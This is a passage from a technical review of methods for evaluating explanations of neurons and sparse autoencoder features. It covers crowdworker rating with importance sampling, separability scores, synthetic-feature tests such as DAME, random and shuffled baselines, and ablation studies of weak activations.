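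SigLIP might also have an unfair advantage, because one SigLIP model chose the concepts and another simulated the activations. Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test with a simulator from a different family, and the advantage remained.

Even the best of these explanations leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng also adapted the replacement test of Bills and colleagues, which gives a score of 1 to a perfect explanation and 0 to one that is no better than using the neuron's average. On ResNet-50, the linear explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short explanation.

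### Paying people to rate the whole range

People can judge almost any description, whereas existing labels cover only the concepts that somebody chose to label. But crowdworkers in these studies usually judge descriptions only against the images that activate a neuron most strongly. Suppose a neuron fires on all kinds of vehicles, and most strongly on red sports cars. Raters who see its top 20 images will agree that "red sports car" and "vehicle" both fit all of them, so their ratings can't show which description is better.

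In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen and colleagues score a label by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept over a whole dataset. Checking 50,000 images for one label costs about $600, so checking 1,000 labels would cost about $600,000.

A small random sample doesn't solve this. If a concept matches a single ImageNet class, only 50 of the 50,000 images show it, and a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of missing all of them. The researchers therefore favour the images that contribute most to the correlation. In the ideal case, the probability of choosing an image would be

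$$q^*(x) \propto |\bar{a}(x)\,\bar{c}(x)|$$

where *ā* is the neuron's activation and *c̄* is the presence of the concept, both rescaled to average zero. Nobody knows *c̄* before the raters have done their work, so SigLIP supplies an estimate. The actual rule mixes the resulting probabilities with a plain random draw *p*:

$$q(x) = 0.8\, q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\, p(x)$$

Because *q* is at least a fifth of *p*, the *p/q* correction described earlier can't give any image a weight above 5. Without the random part, an image whose concept SigLIP had missed would almost never be sampled, and if it were, it could dominate the score.

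This sampling rule cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. An earlier version of the study reported a factor of about 30. The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. When its predictions were close to chance, the rule was only slightly better than random sampling.

The other problem is that raters make mistakes. The final version of the study estimates that crowdworkers are wrong about 23% of the time. If three such raters make independent errors and a concept appears in 1% of images, their majority vote will wrongly mark the concept as present in about 15 images for each image it correctly marks.

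The researchers replaced the vote with Bayes' rule. Let *η* be the error rate and *π* the probability, before any ratings, that the concept is present. If *k* of *m* raters mark the image, the probability becomes

$$P(c \mid k) = \frac{\pi\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k}}{\pi\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^k\,(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

With a rater error rate *η* of 23% and a prior *π* of 5%, the probability that a concept is present is only 15% when two of three raters mark it, although a majority vote would count it as present. The probability rises to 66% when all three mark it. Using SigLIP to set *π* separately for each image gave the most accurate results. But if SigLIP sets *π* to 90%, the probability is still 73% when only one rater marks the concept, so SigLIP's estimate can outweigh two of the three raters.

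Combining ratings with Bayes' rule reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three, and the two techniques together cut the cost by a factor of about 40. Random sampling with majority votes would have cost about $90,000 to reach the same accuracy on 1,000 pairs of a neuron and an explanation. The study cost $2,160, with 180 images per pair, three raters per image and 0.4 cents paid per rating. At that budget, the typical error in a single score is still about 20%, which is small enough to compare averages over 100 neurons but too large to rank individual neurons closely.

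### Which explanations people preferred

The study compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks. The methods were the linear method, CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, which builds explanations from existing labels, and two that use language models, DnD and MAIA. DnD describes the images that activate the neuron most strongly, and MAIA lets a language model run its own experiments on the neuron. Each method gave one description per neuron. The table shows the average correlations with *π* fixed at 5% and with *π* set using SigLIP.

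| Method | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, fixed | ViT-B/16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SigLIP) | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

The linear method ranks first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it is the only one of the five methods designed to explain the full range of activations. They suggest that the two methods based on language models did poorly partly because focusing on strong activations makes their labels too specific.

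That explanation is plausible, but the linear method's lead is less secure than it appears in the SigLIP columns. When *π* was fixed, so that scores depended only on the human raters, its advantage over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either network. The advantage became significant when SigLIP set the starting probabilities, but a SigLIP model had also chosen the linear method's concepts. The five methods also differ in much more than the activations they use. The experiment by Paulo and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of sampling because it changed only the examples shown to the explainer. In that experiment, using top examples lowered scores by two to four points.

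The raters also disagreed a lot. Their agreement was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when they rated images for ten neurons in a separate test. Careless work explains some of the gap, but some explanations were impossible to rate, because MAIA sometimes described a neuron as having "Undetermined Selectivity". A careful expert avoids much of this noise, as in the blind rating from *Towards Monosemanticity*, but can rate far fewer units.

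No method averaged above 0.25, partly because some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as one in ResNet-50 that responds to both trains and invertebrates. A few neurons in ViT-B/16 were much clearer, including one that seems to fire only on mountain goats and ibexes.

These results may not carry over to SAE features. Neurons in the last layers of ResNet-50 are active on many images, so a label that ignores their weaker activations misses a lot. SAE features are inactive on nearly all text and tend to have fewer meanings, and Oikarinen and colleagues expect methods that use top examples to do better on them. Rating text is also slower, because a feature's activation on a word may depend on everything before it, whereas a person can judge 15 photographs in about 15 seconds. Zimmermann and colleagues found in a 2023 study of vision networks that weak activations are harder for people to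 understand even in images.

### Several concepts in one unit

Labelled text lets researchers study SAE features without paying raters. Fereidouni and colleagues used five labelled datasets, including news articles sorted by topic, short texts sorted by emotion, and words sorted by part of speech. For each unit, they compared its activation distributions across concepts.

A unit that fires on two concepts might still distinguish them by how strongly it fires. Suppose a feature fires between 1 and 3 on sports news and between 6 and 8 on business news. A test based only on whether the feature is active would classify it as polysemantic, and its top examples would all be about business. But anyone who knew both ranges could tell from the activation which topic the text was about.

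To measure this, Fereidouni and colleagues compare the spread of all the activations together with the spread within each concept. If *f₁* to *f_k* are a unit's activation distributions for *k* concepts and *M* is their average, the unit's separability is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

Here *H* is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. *D* is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It would be 1 for the sports and business feature. If instead 80% of the sports activations were low and 20% high, 80% of the business activations were high and 20% low, and the two distributions had the same shape within each range, *D* would be about 0.53.

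The next table gives the average separability for units of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and for two SAEs trained on it.

| Dataset | Original neurons | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

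SAE features separate the concepts better in every dataset, and the larger SAE does best. But the averages don't show how many features respond to several concepts at different strengths. Any unit whose activations all come from one concept gets a score of 1, so an SAE can have a higher average because more of its features fire on only one of the listed concepts. Rare features can also get a perfect score by chance. If a feature fires on two news articles and the four topics are equally common, there is a one-in-four chance that both articles have the same topic. Larger SAEs tend to have more rare features, which could explain part of their higher scores.

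The plots of individual units give more direct evidence. Among both the original neurons and the SAE features, the distributions for different news topics overlap completely in some units, overlap partly in others, and are clearly separate in others.

Fereidouni and colleagues also used these distributions to remove a concept from the model. For each activation *x*, their method estimates the probability *π(x)* that it came from the target concept, assuming all concepts are equally common, and replaces *x* with (1 − *π(x)*)*x*. If the target is sports news, an activation typical of sports news shrinks almost to zero, while one typical of business news barely changes. In 38 of 40 comparisons, the method removed the target concept more selectively when applied to SAE features than to the original neurons. When the researchers instead switched the relevant units off completely, SAE features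 did better in only 19 of 40. The strength of a feature's activation seems to contain information about the concept that treating the feature as on or off loses.

The method does not change any activation more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target concept's average, because there are too few examples that far out to estimate the probabilities reliably. The removal therefore excludes the most extreme activations, which would be the top examples in many labelling studies.

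Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SuperActivators*, argue almost the opposite about concept vectors, which are directions that researchers derive for a concept they already have in mind. They describe most activations along these directions as noisy and conclude that only the extreme tail signals the concept reliably. Both findings can be true. Strong activations are enough for detecting a known concept if they are dependable, but finding everything a unit responds to also requires examining the weak activations, because they may come from other concepts.

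Labelled data covers only the concepts that someone has labelled. Even a feature that perfectly separates sports from business may be responding to numbers, team names or the style of a particular newspaper rather than to the topic.

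## Tests in which the right answer is known or constructed

With human raters and labelled datasets, researchers can check a label only against existing examples. They can also build the feature, the text or the network themselves, so that they know the correct label, or at least which result would show that a label is wrong. Tests built this way can catch errors that remain even when a researcher samples ordinary text from every level of activation.

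### A false label with the right on-off pattern

Suppose the bridge feature fires strongly on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, weakly on passages about Alcatraz, and on nothing else. A correct label would be "the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, Alcatraz". The reversed label, "Alcatraz and, more weakly, the Golden Gate Bridge", is false, but it still correctly predicts whether the feature fires, though not how strongly.

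Better sampling can't expose this error. A yes-or-no test compares a label's prediction *ŷ_L(x)* with the true answer *y(x)* on each passage *x*, and adds up the results with weights *w(x)* that depend on the sampling rule:

$$S(L) = \sum_x w(x)\; s\big(\hat y_L(x),\, y(x)\big)$$

Here *s* is the credit for one answer. Two labels that make the same prediction on every passage get the same score, whatever the weights are. Equal-count sampling, hard negatives and thousands of extra passages would not change this.

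Simulation can separate the correct label from the reversed one because the scorer predicts numerical activations, but only if the sample includes intermediate activations. If the sample contains only bridge passages and inactive text, the reversed label leads the scorer to predict a low number for the bridge and zero elsewhere. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so the reversed label could still score 1.

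Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, built 80 artificial features to test which scoring methods catch this error. Each feature follows a rule that gives a high activation on one kind of scene, a medium activation on another and zero on a third. For each feature, they wrote a correct label and a false one of similar length that names the same triggers but swaps the high and medium ones. A language model then scored both labels on 18 sets of three new scenes.

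The table shows how often each method preferred the correct label, counting a tie as half a win. The other methods' shares are calculated from DAME's published leads over them.

| Scoring method | What the scorer predicts | Share won by the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| DAME | The order of three examples | 100% |
| Discretized magnitude | One of several activation levels | 88% |
| Binary detection | Whether the feature fires | 58% |
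| AutoInterp-style | Whether the feature fires | 31% |
| Fuzzing (adapted) | Whether the marking is right | 24% |

DAME, which asks for a ranking, scored the correct label higher for all 80 features, and the method that predicts an activation level did so for 67. The other three methods each did so for at most 22. Binary detection must have tied on at least 49 features to reach its 58%.

The two lowest results came from the AutoInterp-style and fuzzing tests, which scored the false label higher more often than the true one. Following the labels strictly would have produced a tie every time and a score of 50%, so the language model was probably affected by something in the wording. The fuzzing test was also Zhang and Wang's own adaptation, so its result may not carry over to the original method.

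The test suits DAME because DAME's questions have the same three-level form as the features. A scorer that follows the false label will always put the middle-level scene first and so never get the exact order right. The perfect result therefore shows that ranking detects this kind of error, but the test doesn't measure how many real labels contain one.

### How DAME works on real features

DAME stands for Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation. A feature's dominance on a token is its share of the total activation of all features:

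$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

Zhang and Wang rank an SAE's features by average dominance, divide them into quarters and sample 20 from each. Dominance affects which features they test but not how they score a label.

For each feature, the explainer sees the 20 sequences with the highest activations and writes a short label. The researchers form three groups of 20 from the remaining sequences: the strongest, the next strongest and the weakest. In each of 20 questions, the scorer sees one sequence from each group, without the activations, and ranks the three. The score is the share of questions with the right order, so random guessing would score about 17%.

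This is a demanding test, but it covers the activation range unevenly. Taken literally, the recipe uses a feature's 60 strongest sequences and its 20 weakest. If the feature fires in 400 sequences, the test leaves out the 320 in between. The explainer also sees only top examples, so a low score could be due to a label that is too narrow rather than a confusing feature.

The recipe also leaves out rare features. With the typical settings in the appendix, the researchers scan 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens, and a feature must fire in at least 80 of them. The GPT-2 feature for "neurons" mentioned earlier, with a density of 0.033%, would be active on only about eight of those 25,600 tokens. A larger scan would fix this but take more compute.

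Zhang and Wang also compared DAME with a yes-or-no test on real features from two SAEs. On DAME, the most dominant quarter of features scored 11.8 points lower than the rest in one SAE and 9.5 points lower in the other. On the yes-or-no test, the dominant features scored only 0.1 and 0.4 points higher than the rest. Zhang and Wang chose these two SAEs because DAME scores had already shown a gap in them. Across all their SAEs, the average gap was much smaller, 61.8% against 64.1%. The comparison therefore shows that the two kinds of test can give different results on real features, but not how often this happens.

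### Concepts chosen in advance

Researchers can check features without a language model if they generate the network activity themselves. Zhang and Wang produced artificial activity from 128 concepts and trained 210 SAEs on it. Since they knew which concepts were present in every example, they could find the best one-concept label for each feature and measure its recall on fresh examples, corrected for how common the concept is:

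$$\frac{R - p}{1 - p}$$

*R* is the recall and *p* is the share of all examples that contain the concept. A feature that fires only when the concept is present scores 1, and one that fires regardless of the concept scores about 0. The average score was only about 0.1 for SAEs of every size.

In half of these SAEs, the researchers also measured how well each feature's activation correlated with its best-matching concept. The most dominant features had an average correlation of 0.45, against 0.27 for the rest, but they did slightly worse on corrected recall, at about 0.09 against 0.11.

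Correlation gives most weight to strong activations and also rewards a feature for firing whenever the concept is present. Corrected recall counts every firing equally, however weak, and doesn't penalise a feature for missing part of the concept. Even when the true concepts are known, which features are cleaner depends on how much weight weak activations are given.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a similar experiment to test whether SAEs find the right directions. The researchers generated activity from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 features. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, the SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The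 fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%.

Nobody scored labels in that experiment, so we don't know how interpretable the wrong features would have looked. Its artificial concepts also occur independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text. Still, the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct a network's activity fairly well from features that mostly don't match the ones that produced it.

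### Text written to fit a label

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but researchers can still write text for which a label clearly implies whether the unit should fire. If the label is "days of the week", the unit should fire on a sentence about Thursday. This tests precision directly, because the researcher doesn't have to wait for a rare concept to turn up in random text.

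In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's labels for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them among the best that Bills and colleagues had produced. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron fired.

They measured recall in the opposite direction, by searching a large body of text for phrases on which the neuron fired and asking GPT-3.5 whether each phrase fitted the label. Only the precision test therefore used specially written text. They checked the data by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones.

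Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, meaning that the neurons failed to fire on about a third of the phrases that fitted their labels, and about half of the phrases they did fire on didn't fit. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class, but not on "Thursday" in one about grocery shopping. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

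The labels' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero. But labels with higher simulation scores didn't tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 labels had already scored at least 0.8 in simulation, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely. Even so, a researcher couldn't have used the simulation scores to pick out the most accurate of these labels.

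The paper gives an example of how a poor label can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts in a top-and-random test will all contain "2000", so the label fits them. The error can show up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share *p* of all excerpts do, the chance of catching it is

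$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If *p* is 0.1%, the test would miss the error 99.5% of the time. A list of phrases written from the label would include "2001" from the start, and the measured precision would be 50%.

That 50% can differ from the label's precision in ordinary text, because the written test counts "2000" and "2001" equally. If "2000" were nine times as common as "2001" in real text, nine out of ten of the label's predictions there would be correct. A written test is better than a corpus for finding out what a label gets wrong, but worse for finding out how often the mistake will matter.

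The results also depend on how someone interprets the label. English speakers disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and the researchers had to decide before listing the phrases. They also counted any activation above zero as firing, so some of the low recall may come from weak activations that a higher cutoff would have ignored.

The error rates are now mainly of historical interest because they describe labels for an old model's neurons. But similar errors can still go unnoticed in any test that contains few examples close to the concept.

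### Text written to resemble a feature's examples

When a unit doesn't fire on text that fits its label, the label may be too broad, or the label may be correct but the unit may respond unreliably to the concept. The second possibility is a real concern for SAE features because they are a learned approximation of the model and can have their own faults.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests a feature separately from its label by leaving the label out. GPT-4.1-mini is given 15 short passages that activate the feature, ten from the top of the distribution and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations, and is asked to write ten new passages of the same kind. The score is the share of the new passages on which the feature fires.

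The paper calls this share "sensitivity." It is roughly the precision of an ideal label, which would describe the examples and nothing broader. In early trials, adding an automatically written label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, activating passages alone can't measure precision. Suppose that a feature fires on 1,000 passages, all about watermelons. The explanation "watermelons" then has a recall of 100%. Its precision is 100% if the dataset contains no other passages about watermelons, but only 10% if it contains 10,000 in total. The activating passages would be the same in both cases. Random negatives would seldom help, because few of them would mention watermelons.

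The researchers sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They kept 2,061 that fired often enough and still fired on at least 90% of their own examples after those examples were shortened. Of these, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9 in an automated interpretability test. Most of the 1,347 also did well on the new text, but 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

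Those failures would mean little if the generated passages were poor imitations, so annotators compared 102 passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated.

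The human check covers few passages, and with only 24 real ones for comparison it can't rule out a gap of ten points or more. The main result is also less certain for some features than for others, because ten passages give only a rough estimate. A feature that fires on 70% of matching text will fire on five or fewer of ten independent passages about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 could be fairly reliable features that scored low by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 lowest, since such a feature would score 0.2 or less only about once in 600 tests.

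The 6% figure applies only to features that passed the filters, which removed about four-fifths of the features, especially rare ones and those that need a long context. The removed features may be more or less reliable than those that remained. The same method gives lower average scores for larger SAEs.

One known cause of such failures is feature absorption. Training an SAE to keep few features active can produce a general feature that doesn't fire when a more specific one does. For example, a mathematics feature might fire on geometry and statistics but not on algebra, because the SAE has a separate algebra feature. The mathematics feature's activating examples would all fit the label "mathematics", so they wouldn't show that it fails to fire on algebra.

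The test also counts any activation above zero as a success, even though most of the original examples come from the top of the distribution. If the new passages activated a feature at only a tenth of its maximum, the score would still be perfect. Recording how strongly the feature fires on each new passage would show whether text that resembles the top examples produces top activations.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

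A label can have high recall and high precision at every level of activation even if the model didn't learn the feature. To find out how much of a score depends on what the model learned, researchers can replace part of the system with random numbers and repeat the scoring.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the directions used to rebuild the model's activity. In one baseline, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, called the Soft-Frozen Decoder, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In a third, the encoder directions stayed random.

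In the abstract, the baselines have an interpretability score of 0.87 and fully trained SAEs have a score of 0.90. In the main text, the closest baseline is the Soft-Frozen Decoder at 0.88. The test used passages that activated the features at varying strengths, so sampling only top examples can't explain the small gap. Each score is an average over 200 features from a single training run, so it's hard to know how much the gap would change in a repeat of the experiment.

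The result is less damaging to SAEs than it first appears. The rule for the Soft-Frozen Decoder allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. If *r* is its random starting direction and *u* is any direction at right angles to *r*, training can move the feature to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

The model's activity has 2,304 dimensions, so *r* will be nearly at right angles to any particular concept. Training can therefore point *u* almost exactly at the concept, which gives *d* a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. The paper correctly calculates that a random start has almost no chance of already lying within the 0.8 limit of a given concept, but training can align a feature substantially with the concept without bringing it that close.

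The label test depends on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines leave the encoder free to train, so their features can learn to fire on coherent kinds of text. Their high scores are good evidence that interpretable firing doesn't guarantee a correct direction, but they only weakly support the claim that random features are as interpretable as learned ones.

The baseline with a random encoder tests that claim more directly. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. That is still a lot for features that fire according to random directions and learn only a threshold. It agrees with the BERT study described earlier, in which random directions often had top examples with a clear theme. The language model was fully trained, so its activations contained plenty of structure for a random direction to pick up.

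The researchers also compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, a model of images and text, by viewing the images that activated each feature at the 100th, 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles. In two of the four layers, some trained features were clearer than the random ones. In the other two, many trained features were also ambiguous, so looking at several activation levels did not always show which SAE had learned anything.

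### Features of a shuffled network

Bricken and colleagues ran the opposite control, training an SAE properly on a language model that had lost what it had learned. To remove that learning, they randomly shuffled the weights within each matrix of their small one-layer model, which kept the overall distribution of weights but destroyed their arrangement. They then scored the SAE's features with the same automated test, which covers the whole activation range.

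The shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the real model's. Many of them fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature", even at their weakest activations. The real model had fewer single-token features, and those it had were less consistent at low activations. A scorer can predict a feature that always fires on "file" with almost no understanding of language.

Among the remaining features, the order was reversed, with the real model's features scoring higher. The shuffled model's features scored about as badly as ordinary neurons. These features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make much sense of them.

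An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that single-token features score 0.9 in either model, and that other features score 0.6 in the real model and 0.3 in the shuffled one. If 30% of the real model's features and 70% of the shuffled model's respond to single tokens, the median score is 0.6 for the real model and 0.9 for the shuffled one. The shuffled model has the higher median because more of its features are the easy, single-token kind, even though the real model scores at least as high on each kind.

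These single-token features are a problem for anyone who treats consistency as proof of understanding. A feature that fires on every "file" and nothing else has perfect recall and precision at every activation strength, so no sampling rule would lower its score. Yet it can exist in a network that has lost everything it learned, because shuffling still leaves each token with its own pattern of activity, which an SAE can find. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Heap and colleagues (2025) also found SAE features in transformers with random starting weights.

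If a label fits a feature consistently across the whole distribution, that is evidence that the label matches the feature. It doesn't show that the feature reflects something the model learned, since the pattern may come from the text alone. Comparing the scores with those from a shuffled copy of the model helps, if researchers compare single-token features separately from the rest.

The two models differed much more clearly in what their features did to the output. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude each feature's label and asked which tokens the feature should make more likely to come next. The median accuracy was 74% for the real model's features and 50%, the level of chance, for the shuffled model's. The real model's features also scored higher in the human rating, partly because up to 3 of its 14 points depended on sensible effects on the output, and the shuffled model's features got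 none of those points.

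## Whether weak activations affect what the network does

A label that describes only a feature's strongest activations may be good enough if the weaker ones hardly change the network's output. This is the main defence of scoring on top examples. Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. both rely on it, arguing that large activations have the largest effects on the model's predictions, so interpreting those correctly matters most. To test this, researchers have to change activations and measure how the output changes.

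### The linear argument

The argument is strongest for the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Between the features and the output, that model only rescales its activity and multiplies it by fixed matrices. A feature with activation *f(x)* and direction *d* therefore adds roughly

$$\Delta \ell(x) = \frac{f(x)}{s(x)}\; W d$$

to the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token. *W* combines the fixed matrices, and *s(x)* is the rescaling, which depends on the rest of the activity. If *s(x)* stays about the same, doubling the activation doubles what the feature adds to every score.

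The researchers checked this by ablation, setting a feature to zero and running the rest of the model. They ablated the Arabic feature in passages from two activation levels, one about half as strong as the other. The feature helped the model predict Arabic characters at both levels, and its effect was larger where it was more active. This fits the linear argument, but it also means that the middling activations were useful. Similarly, ablating the DNA feature on the characters that introduce a sequence made the model worse at predicting the sequence.

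Even in this simple model, a larger change in a token's score can change its probability less. If a weak activation adds 0.5 to the score of a token with a probability of 50%, the probability rises to 62%. If a strong activation adds 2 to the score of a token already at 99%, the probability rises only to 99.9%.

For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues say that the argument rests on "conjectures and heuristic arguments" and isn't watertight. They point out that large models contain many linear pathways, and that the effect must be linear for sufficiently small activations. For one passage *x*, the approximation is

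$$\Delta m(x) \approx f(x)\,\big(d \cdot g(x)\big)$$

where *m* is some output of interest, such as the score of one token, and *g(x)* is its gradient, which measures how sensitive *m* is to small changes in the layer's activity. The trouble is that *g(x)* changes from passage to passage. An activation of 1 where *d·g* is 0.5 changes the output by 0.5, while an activation of 8 where *d·g* is 0.02 changes it by only 0.16. Large activations may also fall outside the range in which the approximation holds.

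### How much weak activations add up to

Even if each activation's effect is proportional to its size, weak activations can have more total effect than strong ones because there are many more of them. Bricken and colleagues account for this with an "expected value plot", a histogram that weights the count in each range by activation size. The Arabic feature did well on this plot, but it was an easy case because most of its activations were on Arabic text even before weighting.

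The next table does the same for the invented feature from the worked example and adds a column that weights each activation by its square.

| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Share of active tokens | Share of total activation | Share of total squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 70% | 37.8% | 12.5% |
| 25–50% | 20% | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| 50–75% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 33.5% |
| 75–100% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 21.9% |

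The weakest band contributes four times as much total activation as the strongest. Other plausible distributions give similar results. If activations are exponentially distributed, for example, the strongest 1% supply under 6% of the total. So the linear argument justifies weighting each strong activation more heavily than each weak one, but not ignoring the weak ones.

The squared column helps explain why Templeton and colleagues could round small activations to zero without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. Reconstruction error is a sum of squares, so if the existing error is unrelated to the feature's direction, removing an activation of size *f* adds *f²* to it. Removing an activation a tenth as large adds a hundredth as much error. For the invented feature, zeroing the weakest band would remove 70% of the activations and 38% of the total activation, but only 12.5% of the squared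 total. Rounding small activations to zero can therefore reduce the feature's effect on the output much more than it worsens the reconstruction.

### Autoencoders with a threshold

Some SAEs remove weak activations by design. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced the usual ReLU with a function called JumpReLU:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

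Here *z* is the feature's value before the cutoff, and *θ* is a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each feature. The threshold is meant to remove false positives, because *z* is often slightly above zero when the feature's concept is absent. An ordinary SAE can remove them by subtracting a constant from every value, but this also shrinks the true positives. With a constant of 2, a false 1.5 becomes zero and a true 8 becomes 6. A JumpReLU threshold of 2 also turns the 1.5 into zero, but leaves the 8 unchanged. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same rule, so the design is still current.

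Training sets the threshold by trading reconstruction error against a fixed penalty *λ* for every active feature. The threshold settles where dropping an activation of exactly that size would add *λ* to the squared error on average. In the simple case above, where the added error is *θ²*, that happens at

$$\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$$

The threshold does not depend on the model's next-token prediction. Leaving out an activation just below it adds little reconstruction error, but that activation could still affect the output.

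The threshold also doesn't change the language model's own activity. Whatever the SAE leaves out becomes part of its reconstruction error. If weak activity along the bridge direction affects what the model writes about Alcatraz, it will still do so, but a researcher who reads only the feature's activations will no longer see it.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that features from JumpReLU SAEs were about as interpretable as those from Gated and TopK SAEs. All three designs exclude weak activations in some way, so the comparison can't show whether excluding them makes features easier to interpret.

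### The most active features and the most influential ones

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and looked for the features that led to the answer, Sacramento. The model has to connect Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, the Lakers to California, and California to its capital. They ablated every active feature, one token position at a time, and measured how far the score for "Sacramento" fell relative to the score for "Albany".

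The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. By activation across the prompt, the Lakers feature ranked only 70th, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects.

Ranking features by attribution worked much better. Attribution is the product *f(x)(d·g(x))* from the earlier approximation, so it accounts for both the activation and the output's sensitivity. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also in the top ten by ablation. Across the case studies, attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8.

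The researchers call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked", so three out of ten may not be typical. When they compared "Sacramento" with other tokens, they sometimes found less specific features, related to trivia questions or place names in general. With some other prompts, the influential features mostly represented the input text or the upcoming output rather than intermediate steps.

The comparison is also between different features, whereas the defence of top examples is about strong and weak activations of the same feature. Features can have different activation scales, so the California feature could rank 97th on the prompt and still be close to its own maximum. The result shows that activation size is a poor guide to which features matter on a given prompt, but doesn't directly show that a feature's weak activations matter.

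In a second prompt, about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features again had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little. A feature's influence therefore depends on what the model is predicting. To measure the effect of activation strength more directly, a researcher could ablate one feature on many tokens from every activation band, then report the average effect and the number of tokens in each band.

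### Removing only part of a unit's range

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, removed activations only when they fell within a chosen range. For each neuron and each concept, such as sports news, they calculated the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the neuron's activations on text about the concept. They then set the neuron to zero only when its activation lay in

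$$[\,\mu - 2.5\sigma,\; \mu + 2.5\sigma\,]$$

and left it alone otherwise. For comparison, they also set the same neurons to zero at every activation. The next table gives results for the small model Llama-3.2-3B, with 30% of the neurons in its second-to-last layer affected. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, here from Wikipedia, and was 7.0 before any change.

| Dataset and method | Fall in accuracy on the target concept | Fall in accuracy on other concepts | Perplexity |
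|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, all activations | 93 points | 66 points | 12.8 |
| News topics, range only | 94 points | 48 points | 8.0 |
| Encyclopedia categories, all activations | 99 points | 91 points | 12.2 |
| Encyclopedia categories, range only | 99 points | 66 points | 7.9 |

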